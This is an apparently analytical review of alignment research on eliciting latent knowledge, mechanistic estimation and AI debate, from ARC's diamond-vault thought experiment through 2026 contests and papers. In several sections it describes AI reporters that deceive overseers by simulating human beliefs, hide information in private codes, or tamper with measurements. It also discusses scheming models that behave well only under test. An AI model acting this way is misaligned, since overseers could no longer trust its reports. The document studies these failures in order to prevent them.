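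The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as a person would but far more thoroughly, checking all hundred flaws. It matches the operator's labels throughout training, but when the AI later finds an attack that depends on physics no human understands, this reporter answers that the diamond is safe. ARC then considered having AI assistants teach people more about the world, so that the labels would cover more attacks. But gradient descent may pick up some knowledge far more efficiently than people can be taught it. In the hardest version, nothing in the predictor's model of the world corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "robber". ARC called this an ontology mismatch, and it became the main focus of the research.

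Another proposal kept the same labels but penalised suspicious ways of computing the answer. The predictor works out events in some order and produces the video last. The direct translator needs only the computation up to the point where the diamond's location is determined, whereas the human simulator needs the finished video. Training could therefore penalise each reporter for the total of its own computation and the part of the predictor's computation it relies on.

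This fails because the predictor can sometimes determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. For example, a robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond for ever, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft is still undecided. A cheating reporter can stop there and answer "safe". It incurs a smaller penalty than the honest reporter, and if this shortcut ever reduces the penalty during training, training will favour it.

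None of the report's proposals met the worst-case standard. The most promising one relied on the ability of the direct translator, the honest reporter, to reuse computation the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some cleverly chosen dataset would make this saving large enough for training to favor the direct translator.

### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals* then offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample published so far. Entrants could win without solving the problem, as long as ARC needed a new counterexample to rule out their strategy. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000.

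The contest had received 197 proposals when it closed in February 2022. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the top award of $50,000.

The most popular prizewinning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI, for example by letting it reconstruct the predictor's activations. Honest answers should carry more information about the true situation than a human simulator's guesses. But a reporter could encode extra information in its choice of words. If the trainers standardise the wording and check the answers for consistency, the reporter could instead encode the information in claims that nobody can check, such as claims about events on the far side of the Moon. ARC awarded these entries prizes because it accepted that this counterexample needed an extra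 pessimistic assumption.

Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes of answer. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a film of the untouched room, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames of video. The honest answer hardly changes between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, but a human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty works only if similar situations have similar activations. If the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, inserting "not" reverses the meaning while barely changing the activations.

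ARC had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the contest entries. It praised the entries' quality but noted that most explored approaches it had already considered, and said it had underestimated how far the proposals would converge. They may have converged because there are few good ideas to find, or because the entrants had just read ARC's report and thought along the same lines. ARC both supplied the counterexamples and judged the entries, and it admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls", so the contest is weak evidence about whether a solution exists.

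### An impossibility theorem and the gap it leaves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a more formal version of the argument. It describes the trainers, the AI and the world in one causal diagram. It calls an answer honest if the AI considers it the most probable one given what the AI observes, and truthful if the answer is correct.

They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong somewhere outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable AIs may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator.

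The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that such a strategy can't guarantee an honest AI, so one could still result from luck or some natural tendency of training. It also applies only to strategies with no preference among equally capable AIs, so it doesn't cover a strategy that looks inside the network and prefers one mechanism to another. In 2022 ARC had already suspected that any solution would need to "open up the black box". Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the ontology mismatch that worried ARC most.

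### Searching activations for truth without labels

Most experimenters looked inside the network, but they asked whether a method works on particular models, a weaker standard than ARC's. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method intended to find a model's view of what is true without using any correct answers.

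The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They feed both versions to the model and record its activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself stops being the most obvious difference. Then they train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is its probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, training minimises the average of

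L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, so that the probe can't minimise the loss by always answering 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 twice has a loss of 1.45. The formula doesn't distinguish true from false, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever of the two labellings was more accurate.

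"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested an unsupervised probe on ten datasets of two-way questions. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, while the unsupervised probe on its activations stayed above 82%. This is the sort of difference between what a model outputs and what it knows that ARC was looking for, but most of the other models were not misled, so their results do not test for it.

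*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the formula does not single out truth. For any yes/no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. A probe for even word counts therefore gets the same loss as a perfect probe for truth.

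The proof establishes that such probes exist, and experiments showed that training can find them. Farquhar and colleagues gave movie reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half the probes gave her answers on that topic. Those probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting weights.

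Farquhar and colleagues admitted that the probes might have been detecting something simpler than Alice's beliefs, such as whether two words in the prompt matched. Even so, the experiment resembles ARC's human simulator problem. A good language model has to represent what many different people would say, and each person's views are roughly consistent, so consistency cannot identify the model's own views.

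Scott Emmons noticed that a standard statistical technique with no consistency rule did 97–98% as well on Burns and colleagues' data, which suggests that most of their method's accuracy came from the paired statements. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the method sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix for the normalisation step, because removing the most prominent difference between the paired statements leaves the next most prominent one, which need not be knowledge. A better normalisation could remove the effect of irrelevant words such as "banana" and "shed", but it is hard to see how it would distinguish the model's beliefs from those of a character the model is simulating.

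### Models trained to be wrong

Probes can also learn from correct answers, but they are useful for ARC's purpose only if they stay accurate on questions harder than those in their training and when the model's output is false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested both conditions at once in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, 96 models in all, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

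They trained probes only on Alice's easiest quarter of questions, then tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The table shows how much of the gap between these scores each method recovered.

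| Probe | Training data | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired statements | Alice's easy questions, with answers | 75% |
| Difference between the average "true" and "false" activations, on paired statements | Alice's easy questions, with answers | 72% |
| Logistic regression on single statements | Alice's easy questions, with answers | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions, without answers | 54% |
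| Contrast-consistent search | All questions, without answers | 15% |

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on questions that the model was answering wrongly. Unsupervised methods became much worse when they were trained on questions nobody can answer, as the last row shows. This weakens the original case for them, because their main attraction was that they could train on such questions. Contrast-consistent search had one advantage in that it rarely switched to tracking Bob's errors. Probes trained with answers sometimes did so in the network's later layers, so researchers have to choose the layer carefully.

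Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no examples of false output. They recorded how probes in every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the responses, and flagged any prompt whose responses fell far outside it. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, but they did worse on the few datasets where Bob barely differed from Alice after training. A user would still have to decide how unusual a response must be to count as a warning, and ordinary hard questions also produce unusual responses.

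### Tampered measurements, lies and answers in plain language

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and four colleagues, is closer to the example of the diamond in the vault. The researchers trained models to predict several measurements that stand in for an outcome, as cameras stand in for the safety of the diamond. They then trained probes and other detectors only on examples where the measurements were right, and tested whether the detectors could still identify the true outcome when the measurements were wrong. Mallen and colleagues pointed out that this design did not train the models to know the true outcome, so a detector may fail because the model never learned the outcome.

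Lie detectors try to catch a model that gives a false answer despite having the right one. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) used only a model's outputs. They had it give honest and dishonest answers under controlled conditions, asked it unrelated questions afterwards and trained a classifier on the replies. Researchers can label the answers because they know when they told the model to lie. This works only for claims they can check, though, and a model that lies for its own reasons may behave differently.

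In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, language models trained to take in activations and answer questions about them in plain language. Users can ask an oracle any question, whereas a probe answers one fixed question, so oracles are the closest thing yet to ARC's reporter. An oracle has the same weakness as the reporter, because it is trained on cases where the right answer is available and can do well on many of them by learning to guess what a sensible person would expect.

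A natural language autoencoder does not need such answers. One model describes activations in words, another tries to rebuild the activations from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The same idea won the most prizes in ARC's contest, and the same objection applies. A description can contain a private code that lets the second model rebuild the activations, and still mislead a human reader.

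Another recent approach changes how the model is trained. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. At deployment, users ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. ARC considered a version of this in 2022, in which people label data with increasing care and number each label by its level of care. ARC objected that the model may learn to predict what each real evaluator would say, which would leave its behaviour unpredictable at levels of care no real evaluator has reached. This objection concerns the worst case, and current models might still extrapolate sensibly.

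### Where nobody can supply the label

All the scored experiments use questions that people can answer, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the method worked. Mallen and colleagues therefore used questions people find easy to stand in for what humans can check, and questions people find hard for what they can't. This is a reasonable substitute, and it shows that simple probes can track the truth somewhat beyond the questions they were trained on. But the "Bob" behavior was added to a model that had already learned from human writing to represent sums and cities in terms close to ours. ARC's hard case is a model whose picture of the world has no clear counterpart for what people want to ask about, and nobody has tested a method on such a model.

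Experimenters could get somewhat closer by asking questions whose answers people will be able to check later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Researchers could record a probe's readings on today's unanswered questions and score them once the answers are known. This would test knowledge that people lack, but still only knowledge they can eventually recognise.

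In 2021, ARC took seriously the view that honest reporting might be easy in practice and the worst cases might never arise. The experiments support this view, because probes trained on labelled examples performed better than a pessimist would have predicted. The Alice experiments are evidence against it. They show that current models already represent other people's opinions prominently enough to mislead a method that uses no labels.

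Five years later, nobody has produced a training strategy that meets the worst-case standard ARC chose for its goal, so the grade is "only by-products". The by-products are good, though: a precise statement of the problem, a catalogue of ways to fail, and a question that other researchers could turn into experiments. The forecast for the end of 2022 is harder to grade, because a clear sense of why the problem is hard would also have satisfied it. The contest made some progress towards that, and the 2026 theorem made more, but neither isolated the difficulty of ontology mismatch.

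After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more basic mathematical question, how to reason about a computation by assuming that its parts are independent until there is evidence that they are not. ARC described this question as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

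## Heuristic explanations: predicting a network without sampling it

A reporter trained on people's answers may only imitate people, so ARC looked for a way to explain formally why the model's predictions come out right, without asking the model questions. In the vault, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. After a theft with a rigged camera, it shows a diamond for a different reason. A program with an explanation of the normal case could flag the second case, even if nobody understood the thief's trick. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. People would never need to read the explanation, so the model's picture of the world would not have to resemble theirs.

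Predicting a network's behaviour without sampling it calls for something between a proof and a set of test results. Proving useful facts about a large network's average behaviour is usually intractable, and tests show what a network did but not why. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for such a method in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Their approach starts by assuming that quantities are independent, then revises the estimate whenever somebody points out a relationship between them.

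Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n being prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime for about one n in 190. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which makes pairs more common, and similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring the estimate to about one in 145. Mathematicians find this argument convincing although it is not a proof. A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, is a calculation of this kind, which further arguments can correct.

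The programme is based on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if a calculation gives a result that would otherwise be an astonishing coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC adds that the reason should be fairly short when written in the right formal language. A trained network is a calculation with many surprising results, so ARC hopes to find the reasons for those too.

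### Rare failures

Explanations might also help with failures too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who has built a catastrophe detector, a slow and careful AI system that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The developer wants to know how often the detector would fire over some range of inputs, and then train the model until that rate is tiny. Testing random inputs won't work if catastrophes happen once in a billion runs.

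Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities and get one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs in total, while waiting for the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. ARC calls this task low probability estimation. Real networks will not divide so neatly into independent conditions. A model smarter than the detector might also fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

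### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted its first standard for deciding whether its estimates were good enough, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an estimate derived from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as the average of random test runs that use the same amount of computation.

Let M be a network design and θ its weights, and split its input into a context c and a remainder x. ARC conjectures that every design has an estimator G, and that every choice of θ has an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

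- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, G has to be as accurate as an average of 10,000 runs, in about the same time. Without the contexts, π could simply contain the network's average output, and G could return it. An explanation that has to work for many contexts must contain information about how the network works.

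ARC means its principle to be testable but has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 random inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for these outputs has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no reason to extend the result to the other inputs. The rule still allows an estimator to run the network on some inputs, or to choose at random which parts of it to examine. Mike Winer, writing for himself rather than the organisation in his 2026 overview for ARC, applies the rule to components as well. If two neurons move together on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they do so in general.

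This strictness is meant to catch deception. A model that behaves well whenever it might be under test will pass any number of random tests. An estimator that works from the weights would have to account for whatever makes the model behave well, including any calculation about whether it is being tested.

The principle is that a good explanation exists, which doesn't help a developer who cannot find it. In a second version, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and builds π as the weights change, using at most a constant multiple of the compute that training takes. If that multiple were one, producing the model and its explanation would take twice the compute of training alone. Winer gives a reason for watching the training instead of studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn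 anything from its code beyond what it does. If training produced weights like that, the finished network would be unreadable, and only a record of its training would help.

### A network with two neurons

A small calculation shows how an estimate can come from a network's structure alone. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU, which many networks apply to their sums, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network computes y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and outputs ReLU(y − 1). The task is to find the average output.

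Each ReLU(x) has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The means add, and the variances add because the inputs are independent, so y has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682. The simplest method treats y as a bell curve with that mean and variance. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of ReLU is s·φ(m/s) + m·Φ(m/s), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. Here m = 0.798 − 1 = −0.202 and s = 0.826, which gives 0.238, compared with the exact answer of 0.256.

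The estimate is too low because y is lopsided. It equals exactly zero a quarter of the time and has a long right tail, and only values above 1 affect the output. The first two cumulants of a distribution are its mean and variance, and the later ones describe how it departs from a bell curve. The third, κ₃, is the average of (y − mean)³ and measures lopsidedness. It is zero for a bell curve and 0.653 for y.

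To first order, the correction is (κ₃/6)·D, where D is how steeply the fitted bell curve is falling at y = 1, the point where the output starts to rise. D is 0.139, so the correction is 0.015 and the estimate becomes 0.253. The next order has two terms, −0.0151 from the fourth cumulant and +0.0158 from the square of the third, which together bring the estimate to 0.254. Adding only the fourth-cumulant term would return the estimate to 0.238, so an algorithm has to include all the terms of the same order.

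Sampling would need about 800 runs to match the first estimate's typical error and about 28,000 to match the second's. The corrections take a few lines of arithmetic.

Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in the 2022 paper, repeats this calculation through every layer of a network. Neurons in later layers share inputs, so the method also has to track joint cumulants, such as the covariance of each pair. For a layer of 256 neurons, the table of second cumulants has about 65,000 entries and the table of third cumulants has nearly 17 million, though many are duplicates.

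### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) that this method can beat sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Theirs had n neurons in each layer and weights drawn independently at random with variance 2/n, as they might be before training. The inputs followed a bell curve. The algorithm received one network's weights and had to estimate that network's average output without running it on any input.

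The algorithm begins with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and carries cumulants up to some order K through each layer. Multiplying by the weights is straightforward. At each ReLU, the algorithm replaces the rule with a truncated series, as in the two-neuron example. A naive version fails because cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once do not shrink as the network gets wider, and neither do the errors they cause. Wu and colleagues corrected this by calculating those cumulants separately and, when K is odd, tracking one extra number that summarises the next order. The mean squared error then falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

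For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n² and the activation functions to be polynomials, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to other activation functions, and they used ReLU in their experiments.

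They tested networks 256 neurons wide and used about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. With 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm needed about 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage was 10 to 100 times, and sometimes more. With 8 hidden layers, it disappeared once the algorithm tracked fourth cumulants.

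The test of rare events matters more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that the output was the probability of an unusually high value, and gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's error stayed under 30% at probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,700.

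They also trained a student network of width 8 on such estimates, without sampling any inputs. It learned to imitate a random teacher of width 16, though ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. The current method works because activations in a wide random network stay close to a bell curve and depart from it in predictable ways. Training can make a particular high-order cumulant important, one the algorithm is not designed to look for. ARC also concedes that its programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

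ARC has tried one case that involves some training, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. By the end of 2025 it had reported substantial progress but no complete solution. ARC's posts up to late September 2026 include no method that matches sampling on a fully trained network. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC only partly understood one of these models, which has 432 weights.

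### The estimation contest

In May 2026 ARC opened the problem to outsiders through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the contest company AIcrowd. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of a random network and estimated the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. According to AIcrowd, the score combined accuracy with computation used, and contestants could use any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

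The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers, and the best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-cumulant method combined with small trained networks. For Phase 1, ARC raised the depth to 32 layers because it knew its own algorithms performed poorly on deep networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

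*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey that a contestant compiled with help from a language model, helps explain why. The gain from ARC's third-order method was 46-fold at 4 layers but 1.3-fold at 32, where the method also became unstable. Methods that tracked only means and variances had about 40 times the mean squared error of plain sampling. In networks of this kind, an error in the estimated mean stays the same size from one layer to the next, so small errors accumulate over 32 layers. The strongest published entries used sampling, but spread their inputs evenly and put the most effort into neurons whose behaviour was uncertain. Several used cumulant estimates to guide the sampling. The survey covers only published methods, and the leaders, whose errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entries, had published nothing.

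For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method is bounded by a multiple of (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. L/n was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, so with third cumulants (K = 3) the bound falls by a factor of 512. The change seems to have helped, since in September an entry that tracked third cumulants and a simplified fourth had an error at most about 25% above the leaders' errors on the public board. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the prizes depend on a re-run against networks that no contestant has seen.

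The contest does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is that a good estimator exists, even if no one has found it. But Phase 1 used networks with no learned structure, the easiest case ARC could have chosen, and sampling still beat the known mechanistic methods on them.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is its most thorough critic, and ARC has drawn attention to his series of posts. He doubts that anyone can build a formal language for all heuristic arguments, since mathematicians have long used such arguments without one. He worries more about what should count as explained.

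Given the word "Barack", a language model predicts "Obama". The only reason is that the two words appeared together in its training text. Matolcsi calls such a fact an empirical regularity, and an explanation has to accept it as given. But if researchers may accept facts as given, they might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which is the fact they need to explain. Matolcsi knew of no way to separate the regularities an explanation may accept from the ones it must explain.

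ARC's answer in early 2025 was to score explanations by how much of the important behaviour they covered and let an automatic search find the best one within a fixed budget. Matolcsi objected that the search might use its budget on the wrong things. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity connects them. A search that rewards deep explanations might rediscover Newton's theory before it got to the model's motives. To uncover scheming, meaning that the model behaves well in tests in order to gain power later, the search has to break the good behaviour down into a wish for power and a judgement that good behaviour serves it. Scheming may matter little to the model's performance on the training data, so there is no obvious reason a search guided by performance would uncover it.

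Explanations that appeal to goals raise a similar difficulty. People expect to find food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and want to stock them, and a concise account of a world full of agents has to use this kind of reasoning. But the explanation "the system wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is competent" fits equally well whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the camera.

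Christiano answered in 2026, after ARC had changed its plan. ARC no longer accepts any fact about a computation as given. For example, it should be possible to work out mechanistically how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside data may be left unexplained, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation gains nothing by assuming it.

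He also thinks the budget problem has largely gone away. ARC now wants one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that captures all the structure training put there. The estimator handles details with no structure, examining more of them as it gets more computing time. A hidden motive would be part of the learned structure, so the explanation would have to include it. He accepts that there is still a choice about which facts about the outside world to model, such as how a calculator or a website behaves, and he would model whatever is needed to predict the network's training loss. On agents that build other agents, he replied that ARC offers a way to align systems of the current kind but promises nothing about what those systems build.

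These replies are clearer than the plan Matolcsi criticised, and they answer the objection about drawing a line, at least for a program that plays chess. ARC answers it by proposing to explain all of the learned structure, though Matolcsi doubted that anyone could explain even the important parts of a network. Christiano acknowledged that the changes move the difficulty to the earlier steps. For models trained on real text, his answer depends on separating facts about the data from calculations performed on them, which ARC has not yet tried on a working model. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

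### What is still missing

In his overview for ARC, Winer lists five things the plan needs.

| Ingredient | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Working for wide random networks and several other random problems |
| Tools that detect structure as training adds it and turn it into advice for the estimator | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
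| A way to handle real-world inputs, known only through examples | A set of definite technical questions that ARC has hardly begun |
| Something to align to: a mathematically defined score for good behaviour | Very little recent work |
| Anomaly detection by mechanism (optional) | Mostly on the back burner |

The rest matters only if the second ingredient works. Winer suspects that structure is best described by a form of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm, plus a random seed, is enough to recreate AlphaZero, a network that learned those games by playing itself. How to turn such a description into better estimates is an open question, and Winer says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

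He allows an estimator to learn about real-world inputs from samples, as long as it treats the model mechanistically. Nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. Training may also have shaped a model's weights in ways that mislead an estimator based on sampling, which is not a concern with natural data.

The last ingredient, anomaly detection, was the original reason for the approach. It was meant to reveal when a model's predictions look right for the wrong reason. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic. In the meantime, ARC relies on estimating the probability of catastrophe. This requires a trustworthy definition of catastrophe, which anomaly detection was supposed to make less necessary.

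### Christiano's bet

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he came back as executive director. He puts the chance that existing alignment methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. Those methods mostly adjust training in the hope that good behaviour carries over, or monitor the model for bad behaviour. He thinks all of them could fail together if capable models learn to behave well only where bad behaviour would be penalised. Better detection would then reveal the problem but not solve it. He expects any delay people secured would probably last months or years, in conditions too chaotic to develop a new method from scratch. He wants a backup ready before then and considers ARC's the most promising.

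The plan depends on two claims. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search comparable to training could produce it. He thinks this is less likely than not.

Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, do so for models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot answer. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He was recruiting staff in the same post, so he had a reason to make the odds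 look good, but 10% is a modest figure for a director to advertise. Matolcsi reported that his colleagues at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, which he thought was much too high.

Christiano also says the bet is now specific enough that, if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, a period that runs into 2027. He does not say which result would count as failure. Winer's toy examples and the AlgZoo networks are the obvious test cases, and an estimator that matched sampling on networks of that size would be the first evidence that the approach extends from random networks to trained ones.

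### Grades from 2021 to 2026

ARC changed its goals, so each has to be graded separately. The 2021 goal keeps its grade, since nothing in the later work elicits knowledge from a trained model. The 2022 goal of a general formal theory of heuristic arguments was replaced. By Matolcsi's account, ARC had put that project aside by early 2025, and the matching sampling principle then gave ARC a narrower target. Anomaly detection also counts as replaced, though some at ARC still hope to return to it.

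ARC's estimators match or beat sampling, as the matching sampling principle requires, on wide, shallow networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, and on some other random problems. This is a small part of what ARC conjectured, since the principle covers every network design and every choice of weights, but the conjecture was only about a year old when Winer reviewed progress. As a stated goal, the principle is a clear improvement on the earlier ones. A contest was able to show within two months that ARC's methods fell short at 32 layers, whereas in 2022 ARC had to judge proposals by inventing counterexamples to them.

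## Debate between AI systems: what the theory promises

In the vault example, nobody can supply the correct answer in the cases that matter most. ARC looked for that answer inside the network. Scalable oversight researchers try to help people work it out themselves, well enough to train an AI system on questions far beyond their ability. One way is to have a second AI system argue against the first.

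In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge. They hypothesized that if both systems argued as well as possible, the judge would get honest information far beyond what the judge could have worked out alone. If so, a person with little time could supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

### The game

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
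2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

Developers can train one network to play both sides, as with AlphaZero. Once training ends, a user needs only the answers from step 2.

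Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate before a judge where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full comparison of the two places. The debate ends when neither debater can say anything that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because a debater who changes the subject loses. Irving and colleagues compared this to watching one game between two strong Go players. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but a novice who can count the final score still learns something about which player had the better position.

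### Why a short debate can settle a long question

To see how far debate could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The questions this judge can settle depend on who is helping it.

| Help for the judge | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
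| None | Those it can answer itself in polynomial time | P |
| One AI system that proposes solutions | Those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time | NP |
| Two AI systems that debate for a polynomial number of turns | Those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which best play in the debate gives the right answer. The proof uses the standard fact that any question in PSPACE can be rewritten in the form "is there a move x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a move x₂, and so on, that ends in a position the judge accepts?" The answer is yes exactly when the first player can force a win in this game, so Alice and Bob can settle the question by playing it.

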